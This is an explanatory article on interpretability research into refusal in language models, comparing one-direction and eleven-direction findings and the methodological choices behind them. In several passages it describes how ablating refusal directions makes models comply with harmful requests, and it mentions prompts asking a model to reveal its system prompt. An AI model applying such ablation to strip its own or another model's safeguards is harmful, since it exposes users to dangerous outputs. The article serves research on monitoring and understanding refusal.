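# How the choice of behavior categories shapes what studies find inside and about language models

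## Behavior categories and what researchers look for inside models

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network behaves by examining the intermediate numbers it computes. In a large language model, they look for numbers that change when the model refuses a request, flatters a user or takes on a persona. To search for refusal, they must first decide what counts as a refusal, so they begin with a taxonomy, a list of behavior categories with a definition and example prompts for each. The choice of taxonomy affects what they report, sometimes a great deal.

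How researchers categorize refusals affects what they find inside a model. A chat model may decline to plan a burglary, decline to write a racist joke, reply that it cannot open a photo, or ask for details when a question makes no sense. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues put all kinds of harmful requests into one class and compared them with harmless instructions. In each of 13 open chat models, they found that a single pattern of internal activity, called a "direction", controlled refusal. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues sorted refusals into eleven classes and found eleven directions, many of them clearly different from one another.

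Treating refusal as one class naturally leads to the conclusion that a single mechanism controls it, while dividing it into eleven makes it look more like a family of behaviors, each with its own mechanism. The two studies disagree partly because both used a method that returns one direction per class. They also covered different kinds of requests. Arditi and colleagues sampled only harmful ones, while several of the eleven classes used by Joad and colleagues contain requests that are impossible or unclear. The number of directions doesn't show how far apart they lie or whether they have different effects, and the evidence on those questions was mixed. When Joad and colleagues steered a model along any of the eleven directions, refusals rose in much the same way, and mostly the wording varied.

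A finding about the inside of a language model may reflect the model itself or the list of behavior categories the researchers started with. For example, a developer who wants to monitor refusal, or to stop others from removing it, needs to know whether to watch one direction in the model's activations or eleven.

### Activations, directions and the tools for finding them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector, or long list of numbers, called an activation for every token. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a layer changes the activation. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, then a feed-forward block works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to a running total called the residual stream.

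$$\mathbf{x}^{\text{next layer}} = \mathbf{x}^{\text{this layer}} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

Researchers have to choose which layer and token to read the activation from. In studies of refusal, they often read it at the last token before the reply begins.

Researchers can treat each activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space that they take to stand for a concept or behavior. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to such directions. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which some concepts work this way, from a strong version, in which all of them do (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). They regard the weak version as well supported and the strong version as false for some models.

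The commonest recipe for a direction is the difference in means. Researchers run two pools of prompts through the model, the category $A$ and a contrast set $B$, average the activations in each pool, and subtract:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\mathbf{x}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B}\mathbf{x}(t)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}(t)$ is the activation for prompt $t$ at the chosen layer and token. Many studies then divide $\mathbf{r}$ by its length, so only its direction remains. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses this method with 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts.

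Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space with this many dimensions nearly always score close to 0. The eleven refusal directions typically score 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, so they overlap considerably but still differ a good deal.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labeled examples to read a category off a model's activations. If the probe is linear, its weights form a direction in activation space. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probing can find only concepts that someone has already defined well enough to label, and that a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

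Steering and ablation go further, because they change the activations and then check the behavior. Steering adds a direction $\mathbf{r}$ at some strength $\alpha$. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction, here scaled to length one and written $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$:

$$\text{steering: } \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{r} \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

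Researchers can also ablate a single unit by setting its value to zero or to its average. The effect of steering varies with the layer, the strength, the prompts and the model's architecture, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), and a vector that improves one behavior may make the text less coherent or trigger unrelated behavior.

Researchers study units of several sizes inside a model. One is the neuron, which is a single entry in the intermediate vector that the feed-forward block computes for each token. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) call a neuron monosemantic if it activates for exactly one recognizable property of the text and polysemantic if it activates for several unrelated ones. Polysemantic neurons arise because a network can represent more properties than it has neurons by letting several properties share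 a neuron, which is called superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo it. Researchers train this separate small network to rewrite each activation $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, typically 16 to 128 times as long as the activation itself. Training makes the following quantity small:

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert_1$$

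The rewritten activation is $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the vector $\mathbf{a}$ records how strongly each dictionary entry, called a latent, contributes, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly training favors using few latents. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) notes that this training is unsupervised, so unlike a probe's training, it uses no category labels. Someone still has to interpret what each latent stands for afterwards.

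The largest units are experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, many parallel feed-forward networks replace a single one, and a router scores them for every token. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) write the output as $\mathbf{y} = \sum_i g_i E_i(\mathbf{x})$, where $E_i$ is an expert and $g_i$ is its weight. The router selects a small group of experts, and all others have a weight of zero.

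### Specialist units, clean directions and distributed codes

A specialist unit is a neuron, latent or expert that responds mainly to one category. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes the view that each expert specializes in a single, coherent domain as a leading hypothesis. To find specialist units, researchers usually start by feeding in text from one category, recording how strongly or how often each unit responds, and keeping the top-ranked units. Zhang and colleagues treat such rankings as a first pass only, since a strongly active unit may have no effect on the output, and the relevant units stay inactive if the dataset never elicits the behavior. A probe that predicts the label on unseen text from a single neuron provides better evidence. An ablation that damages the behavior and leaves others intact is stronger still.

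Whether a neuron counts as a specialist also depends on the label. Gurnee and colleagues concede that "exactly one" property is an imprecise standard, because it depends on what counts as one property and what counts as several related ones. They suggest checking a probe's precision, the share of its positive calls that are correct, and its recall, the share of the category it catches. High recall with low precision may mean the neuron is polysemantic or tracks something broader than the label. High precision with low recall may mean it tracks something narrower, such as French nouns when the label is "French".

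A clean direction is a single vector in a model's activation space that separates a category from its contrast set and also controls the behavior. Researchers normally test whether a direction is clean by steering with it and ablating it on prompts they did not use to compute it, and by checking that the model's other abilities stay intact. Steering shows that the direction is enough to cause the behavior, but ablation is needed to show that the behavior depends on it, because steering can produce refusals, for example, through a mechanism the model rarely uses without steering. Careful researchers also recompute the direction from new prompts in the same category to check whether it changes.

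A distributed code spreads information about a category over many units, none of them specific to that category. The standard evidence comes from a series of probes, each limited to $k$ neurons. Herbst and colleagues rank neurons by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the concept, then train a probe on only the top $k$, for $k$ from 1 to 64. If a probe on one neuron does nearly as well as a probe on 64, that neuron is something like a specialist for the concept. If accuracy starts low and climbs with $k$, the code is distributed, and ablating any single unit should change little.

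These descriptions can overlap. A direction usually has some weight on many neurons, so a category may have a clean direction but no specialist neuron. A coarse label can also make specialist neurons look like a distributed code. If a category combines five behaviors that each have a dedicated neuron, a one-neuron probe will do badly and a five-neuron probe will do well.

### Top-down and bottom-up taxonomies

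Researchers choose the categories in a top-down taxonomy before they look at the model, often drawing them from a usage policy or a psychological theory. For example, SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model ought to refuse, has 44 categories in four groups: hate speech, help with crimes or torts, potentially inappropriate topics, and unqualified professional advice. In the version that Joad and colleagues used, with ten prompts per category, crimes and torts account for 190 of the 440 prompts and hate speech for 50. A developer can learn from such a list which requests worry people, but the model may not group requests in the same way.

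A bottom-up taxonomy is derived from data. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) built one for the steps that reasoning models take when they work through a problem in writing. They averaged the activations within each sentence of the models' reasoning and trained a deliberately small sparse autoencoder (5 to 50 latents) on the averages. Each latent became a category. A language model then wrote a title and description for each category after reading 100 of the sentences that activated the latent most strongly and 100 random sentences from the same cluster. Venhoff and colleagues argue that this naming step brings in no prior assumptions about which categories should exist. That seems right for the clusters but less clearly so for the names, which most readers will remember. People also chose the sentence as the unit, the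 range of autoencoder sizes, and the rule for scoring one candidate list of categories against another.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish concept-based interpretability, in which researchers start from a role and look for the component that fills it, from reverse engineering, in which they take the network apart and then try to determine what each component does. Top-down taxonomies fit naturally with the concept-based approach, but researchers can also use it with categories found in other ways. Venhoff and colleagues, for example, derived their categories from one model's activations and then looked in another model for a direction to match each.

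### Where categories enter a study

Behavior categories enter a study at five points: the choice of classes, the example prompts, the contrast set, the labeler or judge, and the summary statistic. A team can change its result by changing any of these, even if it keeps the model and method fixed.

The most visible choice is which classes to use, and researchers often base it more on convenience than on theory. The eleven refusal classes follow the labels of four existing benchmarks: five from one, four from SORRY-Bench, and one each from the other two. Two of the eleven are general "safety" classes that differ mainly in their source benchmark. Researchers who trace a model's computation step by step face the same choice, because they start by selecting a task and deciding where it begins and ends.

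The example prompts determine what each named class means in practice. In a difference in means, "hate speech" is whatever the sampled prompts have in common, and the samples can be small. Joad and colleagues used 32 prompts per class, and Arditi and colleagues used 128. Researchers must also decide whether to sort examples by the request or by the model's response. Joad and colleagues use both, separating harmful requests the model refused from harmful ones it answered, and likewise for benign requests. They then subtract the average for "benign and answered" from the average for "harmful and refused". These groups differ both in the harmfulness of the request and in whether the model refused, and the subtraction alone cannot separate the two.

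The contrast set deserves more attention than it gets, because it affects what a probe detects. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for "is a politician", whose positive examples are all politicians. If the contrast set consists of the names of people who aren't politicians, the probe may respond to anything political, such as the name of a party. If it consists of random tokens, hardly any of which concern people, the probe may simply detect persons. In the eleven-class study, ten of the classes share one pool of benign prompts, so differences among those ten directions come from the refusal examples. This is a sensible control, but it leaves open how a different benign pool would have affected the directions.

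Studies also need a way to decide whether the behavior occurred. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so an apology followed by full instructions still counted. They also used a classifier that labels replies safe or unsafe, to cover what the phrase list misses. Joad and colleagues used WildGuard, which classifies replies as refusal or compliance. Those two labels don't distinguish a refusal that claims inability from one that cites the law, so they added another judge with five labels to measure that difference.

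Researchers choose the summary statistic last, and that choice can determine a study's main conclusion. The eleven directions are clearly distinct by cosine similarity, which compares their orientations, but steering with any of them has nearly the same effect on the refusal rate, which measures one coarse behavior.

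## Why the same activations can yield one direction or many

A little algebra shows how eleven distinct refusal directions can have almost the same effect on a model, and how one team could correctly report one direction while another reports eleven from the same activations.

### A shared part and eleven specific parts

Suppose a model represents each of 11 categories as the sum of a shared part, $\mathbf{s}$, and a specific part, $\mathbf{d}_i$. The shared part might mean "refuse this", and the specific part might reflect what distinguishes the category, such as drugs or medical advice. This example is hypothetical, and real activations never divide this neatly.

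$$\mathbf{v}_i = \mathbf{s} + \mathbf{d}_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 11$$

Let all twelve parts have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. Each category vector then has a squared length of 2. Any two of them have only $\mathbf{s}$ in common, so their dot product is 1, and their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

A team that computes a separate vector for each category will find every pair 60 degrees apart, and can fairly report eleven distinct directions.

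Another team puts all the prompts into one class, with equal numbers from each category. Its difference in means is the average of the eleven vectors:

$$\bar{\mathbf{v}} = \mathbf{s} + \frac{1}{11}\sum_{i=1}^{11}\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \cos(\bar{\mathbf{v}}, \mathbf{s}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/11}} \approx 0.96$$

The specific parts mostly average out, because the average of eleven perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a squared length of only 1/11. The result is very close to $\mathbf{s}$, so this team will report one direction.

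The example also explains the steering result. If refusal depends only on $\mathbf{s}$, then adding any of the eleven vectors at the same strength pushes the model toward refusal by the same amount. The leftover $\mathbf{d}_i$ can only affect other things, such as the wording. With ablation, however, the choice of vector matters. When a prompt from category 2 produces an activation containing $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{d}_2$, ablating $\mathbf{v}_1$ removes only half of $\mathbf{s}$, while ablating the pooled vector $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$ removes all of it. Joad and colleagues saw something similar in real models, where most single-category directions had little effect when ablated across categories and a direction from mixed prompts had a large effect.

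Researchers often summarize a set of vectors by counting how many perpendicular components account for most of its total squared length. Here the total is 22. The leading component points along $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$ and accounts for 12 of it, or 55%. Ten other components account for 1 each. One component is enough to reach half of the total, but reaching 80% takes seven, 90% takes nine and 95% takes ten. Whether these categories count as "low-dimensional" depends on the threshold, which the activations don't determine.

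Standard principal component analysis subtracts the average vector before looking for components. In this example, that removes the shared part and leaves ten equal components, so a team using the standard method would find no dominant direction. The number of categories also matters. With two categories of the same kind, the leading component would account for 75% of the total. With 44, the number in SORRY-Bench, it would account for 51%, and reaching 90% would take 36 components.

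### How a shared contrast set makes categories look alike

In the made-up example, the shared part belongs to the categories. It can also come from the contrast set. If $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the average activations for two categories and $\mathbf{n}$ is the average for a pool of harmless prompts, the two directions are

$$\mathbf{v}_A = \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{n}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_B = \mathbf{b} - \mathbf{n}$$

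Both contain $-\mathbf{n}$, which plays exactly the role that $\mathbf{s}$ played before.

If the three averages are unrelated and equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions are the sides that meet at the harmless average, so the angle between them is 60 degrees and their cosine is 0.5. The directions look partly alike even though the categories share no mechanism. Eleven such categories and one harmless pool would reproduce every number in the previous example, including the 55%.

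So 0.5 is often a better baseline than 0 for directions that share a contrast set, though even that figure depends on the harmless prompts in the set. Suppose the averages for the two categories and the harmless prompts lie at right angles to each other as seen from a common center, with both category averages one unit away. The cosine between the two directions is then 0.5 if the harmless average is also one unit away, 0.8 if it is two units away, and 0.2 if it is half a unit away. A team could get any of these values by changing only the harmless prompts.

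The typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 among the eleven refusal directions lie on either side of this baseline, and ten of those directions share a pool. When Joad and colleagues recomputed the directions from fresh samples, directions for the same category agreed at about 0.95 or more. This rules out sampling noise as the reason categories differ, but not the triangle, because a fresh sample from the same pool leaves the harmless average roughly where it was. The cosines alone can't show whether the directions share a large mechanism or none.

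Any material that two sets of examples share can also make their directions look more alike. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) examines emotion directions in a speech model, computed from recordings by ten speakers. The researchers built directions separately from each half of the speakers and compared them across halves. They found that roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions had come from the shared voices. The two "angry" directions, built from different speakers, had a similarity of 0.65, while "angry" and "surprise" had a similarity of 0.60, so those two emotions were barely distinguishable. The two "sad" directions were far more similar to each other than to the direction for any other emotion, by a margin of 0.58.

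### Comparing categories head to head

One remedy is to leave out the harmless pool and compare the categories with each other. The pool then drops out of the calculation:

$$\mathbf{v}_A - \mathbf{v}_B = (\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{n}) - (\mathbf{b} - \mathbf{n}) = \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}$$

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, made this comparison for two kinds of refusal in the open model Gemma-2-9B-IT. Harmful prompts asked for information such as how to make sarin, and self-reference prompts asked the model to reveal its system prompt or safety rules. They first fitted a linear classifier to separate each group from neutral factual questions, and the two directions had a cosine of 0.25. To check that the neutral questions had not produced this geometry, they fitted another classifier directly on harmful against self-reference prompts. It separated the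 groups perfectly in cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on most of the examples and tests on the rest. Along the new axis, harmful prompts averaged +81 and self-reference prompts averaged −78, with the neutral questions at about +3.

Comparing the two groups directly does show that they occupy different regions, whatever the neutral pool looks like. This is a good way to study how categories differ, but it cancels everything they have in common, including any shared mechanism. A more serious problem here is that it also leaves open what the difference consists of.

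### Why perfect separation is easy to get

When a classifier is fitted on few examples with many dimensions, perfect separation of two categories is no evidence that the model distinguishes them. Khindkar and Povarova fitted each classifier on 20 prompts, ten per category, using activations with 3,584 entries. They note that any linear classifier would separate the categories perfectly under those conditions, and they use the classifier only to propose directions for later tests.

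The reason is a result that Thomas Cover published in 1965. It concerns points in general position, which means that no point in any group of $N$ or fewer can be written as a combination of the others, where $N$ is the number of dimensions. Activations from 20 different prompts will nearly always satisfy this. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the number of ways to divide $p$ such points into two classes that a flat boundary can separate perfectly:

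$$C(p, N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

The derivation adds one point at a time. Each existing division is still possible with the new point on at least one side of the boundary. If the boundary can also pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so that division counts twice. Counting the divisions whose boundary can pass through a given point is the same problem with one dimension fewer, which gives $C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N-1)$. Repeating this step leads to the formula.

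When there are no more points than dimensions, the sum covers every binomial coefficient and equals $2^{p-1}$, so $C(p, N) = 2^p$, the number of possible labelings. For 20 prompts in 3,584 dimensions, the classifier can perfectly separate the two labels under all 1,048,576 possible assignments, including those chosen by coin flips, because it has 3,584 adjustable weights and only 20 conditions to meet. The chance that a random labeling is separable falls to one half only when there are twice as many points as dimensions, which here means 7,168 prompts.

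Testing on held-out prompts removes this problem. A classifier fitted to coin-flip labels will get about half of the new prompts right, so high accuracy on new prompts means the labels follow some regularity in the activations. The perfect cross-validation score in the head-to-head test is evidence of such a regularity, although the test used only 20 prompts.

The classifier may be separating the prompts by topic alone. Every harmful prompt in that study concerns something like poison, weapons or fraud, and every self-reference prompt concerns the model's own instructions. A classifier that detected only talk of system prompts would pass the held-out test without detecting anything about refusal, because the held-out prompts differ in topic in the same way. A classifier could separate cooking questions from astronomy questions just as well, but that would not show that the model has a distinct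 mechanism for cooking.

A difference in means can also pick up the topic of the examples. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests this on ten concepts, using one set of examples with a natural mix of topics and another of equal size in which about 90% came from a single cluster of topics. With the skewed set, the vector from a standard averaging method had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the simple difference in means gave a score of 0.583. Most lists of behavior categories are skewed in this way, since categories like "malware" and "adult content" are partly topics by definition.

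Matching the prompts is a better safeguard than holding some out. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, pair each harmful request with a harmless one of nearly the same form. In one pair, both requests ask for a plan for a hidden indoor growing operation, one for illegal cannabis and the other for heirloom tomatoes. Matching doesn't remove every difference in subject, but a classifier can no longer succeed just by detecting requests about growing plants indoors.

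### Control tasks and random directions

An older worry about probes is that they may learn a task themselves rather than reveal what a model has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this while studying whether ELMo, a 2018 language model, represented parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags had nothing to do with grammar, a probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

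Two probes that looked equally good on the real task turned out to be very different:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The probe with a hidden layer could memorize almost anything, so its 97.3% accuracy was weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes the word easier to identify.

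*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this sort of control task is nothing like language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control, so the best possible solution is a lookup table. The objection seems right, and it means selectivity is informative only when the control captures a shortcut the probe might be using.

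*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) designs its controls around a suspected shortcut. It uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe might do well just by detecting position. In one control, all activations at a given position get the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by detecting position. In the other, the researchers shuffle the real labels among activations at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes trained on the real labels beat this shuffled control by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. The same approach would suit behavior categories, with topic in place of position, if each topic includes prompts with both labels.

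Steering needs a different control, because pushing activations far enough in any direction can change what a model writes. Researchers therefore add a random vector of the same length and check whether it has a similar effect, which it usually doesn't. A small check in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that a random direction moved the judged behavior score by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. When Khindkar and Povarova added their harmful-request direction to self-reference prompts, the rate of safety vocabulary such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions gave rates between 1.13 and 2.16.

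A random vector is a weak rival, though. It shows that the chosen direction does something special, but not that the category's name describes what it does. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, compared each vector with one built in the same way for a competing category. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarian ethics, which judges it by the welfare it produces. In both cases the contrast set was the same dilemmas with a neutral instruction. They split the two vectors into their average and half their difference:

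$$\mathbf{v}_K = \mathbf{s} + \mathbf{d}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_U = \mathbf{s} - \mathbf{d}$$

The part that distinguished the frameworks, $\mathbf{d}$, made up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length. The rest mostly represented a general request to apply some ethical framework.

The models' behavior matched the geometry. Xu and Sun scored every answer from 0 to 1 for Kantian reasoning and for utilitarian reasoning. Asking for a framework in the prompt shifted the gap between the two scores toward that framework by 0.74 to 0.98 points in the three models. Steering with either the Kantian or the utilitarian vector, however, moved both scores in nearly the same way, and the correct vector's average advantage was at most about 0.05 points. At the higher of two steering strengths, 5% to 31% of the paired answers were identical word for word. Comparison with a random vector could not have exposed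 this overlap, because a random vector does not encode a request to apply a framework, so the general effect of that request stays in the result. The competing framework's vector encodes the same request, so subtracting its effect removes most of that general effect.

Using $\mathbf{d}$ alone, as a head-to-head comparison would, helped only a little. At its natural length, it had about a tenth of the effect of prompting, and a random vector as long as the original framework vectors did equally well. Scaled up, it reached a quarter to four tenths of prompting's effect before the quality of the answers fell too far. Not every pair of categories has this problem. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had much less in common than the framework vectors did, and each moved answers toward its own tone.

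### Orthogonal directions that affect each other

Cosines describe how directions are arranged at one layer. Steering and ablation show how the rest of the model responds to a change, which can lead to a quite different answer. Khindkar and Povarova switched off the 250 sparse autoencoder latents most closely tied to each of their categories. Without the harmful-request latents, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 100% to 55%, while refusals of self-reference prompts stayed at 100%. Without the self-reference latents, refusals of self-reference prompts fell to 35%, while refusals of harmful prompts were still 95%. This is much better evidence for separate mechanisms than a cosine of 0.25, but it is limited. The test used only 10 to 20 prompts per category, and a second judge found that the model mostly replaced formal refusals of self-reference prompts with softer deflections and revealed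 little more than before.

It is tempting to assume that orthogonal directions are independent. At a single layer they are, in a narrow sense. If $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are at right angles, ablating $\mathbf{v}$ leaves the amount of $\mathbf{r}$ in the activation unchanged:

$$\mathbf{r}\cdot\big(\mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}})\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}\big) = \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x}$$

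But the next layer computes its output from the whole activation. A neuron there might respond to $\mathbf{v}$ and add a component along $\mathbf{r}$. Ablating $\mathbf{v}$ would stop that neuron from activating, so the component along $\mathbf{r}$ would shrink one layer later.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to find a direction that controlled refusal and was exactly orthogonal to the usual difference-in-means direction. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. Park and colleagues report that adding, at one layer, a direction orthogonal to general harmfulness usually strengthened general harmfulness in later layers.

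Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter standard, called representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating one doesn't change how strongly the other appears at any layer:

$$\cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}, \mathbf{r}\big) = \cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mathbf{v}}, \mathbf{r}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}, \mathbf{v}\big) = \cos\big(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mathbf{r}}, \mathbf{v}\big) \quad\text{for every layer } l$$

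A search that penalized breaking this rule still found several directions whose removal made models comply with harmful requests more often than removing random ones did. Each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several at once worked better than ablating any one of them, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. This suggests that the independent directions act on different parts of the refusal process.

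The same team also looked for regions of directions that control refusal. They searched for perpendicular vectors that control refusal both individually and in any mixture with no negative weights. These mixtures form a concept cone. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, though the worst directions in a cone became much less effective as dimensions were added, especially in smaller models. A cone with two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions, so there is no single answer to how many refusal directions even one model has.

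Wollschläger and colleagues put all harmful requests in one class, as Arditi and colleagues had, instead of splitting refusal into categories. They found several directions because their search, unlike a difference in means, could return more than one. The search has its own bias because it optimized every direction toward the same target replies, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

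## Refusal: one direction or a different one for each reason

Most research on refusal directions builds on the contrast between harmful and harmless instructions that Arditi and colleagues set up in 2024. They took the harmful instructions from four datasets and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general-purpose collection. For each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they compared candidate directions from different layers and token positions and kept the most effective one. Harmfulness was the only reason the prompts gave the models to refuse, so the experiment could not have revealed separate directions for separate reasons.

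An example in "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" suggests that the refusal direction carries a particular reason for refusing. When a user asks about the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B normally gives a list. With the refusal direction added, it declined on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The request was harmless, so that reason must have come from the added direction. A direction computed from impossible requests might produce a different reason.

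### Eleven classes from four benchmarks

Joad and colleagues used eleven classes. Four are the groups in SORRY-Bench, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Five come from CoCoNot, a benchmark of requests that a model should not simply carry out. These are safety concerns, "humanizing" requests that treat the model as a person, unsupported requests such as transcribing audio, incomplete requests, and indeterminate requests, which are too ambiguous to answer. The last two are a general class of harmful requests from WildGuardMix and a class from XSTest, a benchmark for detecting excessive caution.

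The label on the XSTest class is misleading. Joad and colleagues call the class "over-refusal" and describe it as benign requests that models wrongly refuse, but according to their appendix, the prompts on the refusal side are the ones XSTest marks as unsafe. That would explain why the resulting direction resembles the one for crimes, with a cosine similarity of about 0.7.

In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosine similarity between the directions for two classes ranges from −0.06 (incomplete requests and the XSTest class) to 0.92 (hate speech and crimes). A clustering algorithm divided the eleven directions most cleanly into two groups, which roughly match the distinction a person would make between being unwilling and being unable to answer. One group contains the seven safety and content-policy classes, and the other the four CoCoNot classes in which the request is impossible or unclear.

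### Similar refusal rates, different excuses

Joad and colleagues tested the directions by steering Gemma, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat along each one. They used 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each set. At the strength they report for Gemma, each of the eleven directions made it refuse at least 92% of the prompts in both sets. They conclude that the directions act like a single control knob.

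The evidence that the directions act as a single control is weaker than it looks, because their effects can't differ much once a model refuses almost everything. At an intermediate strength, the seven safety and policy directions made Gemma refuse 96% to 100% of the benign prompts, while the other four made it refuse 47% to 71%. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the directions have nearly identical effects only at the high end. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no net effect on refusal rates even at the reported strength. A shared component could still explain most of these differences. Every direction has the same length, so one that contains less of the shared component would have to be applied more strongly to produce the same number of refusals.

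The directions differ more clearly in the excuses they produce. When a user asks how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the humanizing direction says it is not a person and cannot act in the world. The incomplete direction makes it say it does not understand, and the professional-advice direction makes it add that it is not a lawyer. Joad and colleagues had a language model sort 25 replies per direction by the reason given. The table shows the most common result for each direction and its share of the replies.

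| Class behind the direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | Inability, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
| Unsupported | Inability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Inability, 84% |
| Indeterminate | Inability, 92% | Safety, 48% | Inability, 80% |
| Incomplete | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| Seven safety and policy classes | Safety, 56–100% | Safety, 68–92% | Safety, 96–100% |

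The pattern is strong in Gemma and much weaker in Llama. Even in Gemma, eleven directions produce only three main excuses, since the seven safety and policy directions all lead mostly to safety refusals. This is partly because the judge had one label for every refusal that called a request harmful, illegal or unethical, so it could not distinguish a moral objection from a legal one.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) proposes a finer taxonomy with three layers: whether the model did what the user asked, its reason if it did not, and how it phrased the refusal. It distinguishes refusals that cite a provider's rules from those that cite ethics. With labels like these, researchers could test whether a direction changes the reason for a refusal or only the phrasing, two effects that the five-label judge cannot distinguish well.

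### What the benchmarks contribute

CoCoNot and WildGuardMix both include a general safety class, but the directions for these two classes have a cosine similarity of only 0.66. The CoCoNot safety direction is closer to the direction for CoCoNot's indeterminate requests (0.72), even though those requests are ambiguous rather than dangerous.

The gap is much too large to be sampling noise. The direction changes much more between two benchmarks' ideas of "safety" than between hate speech and crimes within SORRY-Bench. But the source of the prompts is not the only influence. Similar content can also bring classes from different benchmarks together, as CoCoNot's safety direction is closest of all to SORRY-Bench's direction for crimes, at 0.89.

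Part of the benchmark effect probably comes from the contrast set. Ten of the classes use benign prompts from WildGuardMix. For WildGuardMix's own class, both sides of the subtraction come from the same benchmark, so whatever is typical of its prompts cancels out. The same happens for the XSTest class, which uses benign prompts from XSTest. The SORRY-Bench and CoCoNot classes use benign prompts from WildGuardMix, so each of their directions includes the difference in style between the two benchmarks being compared.

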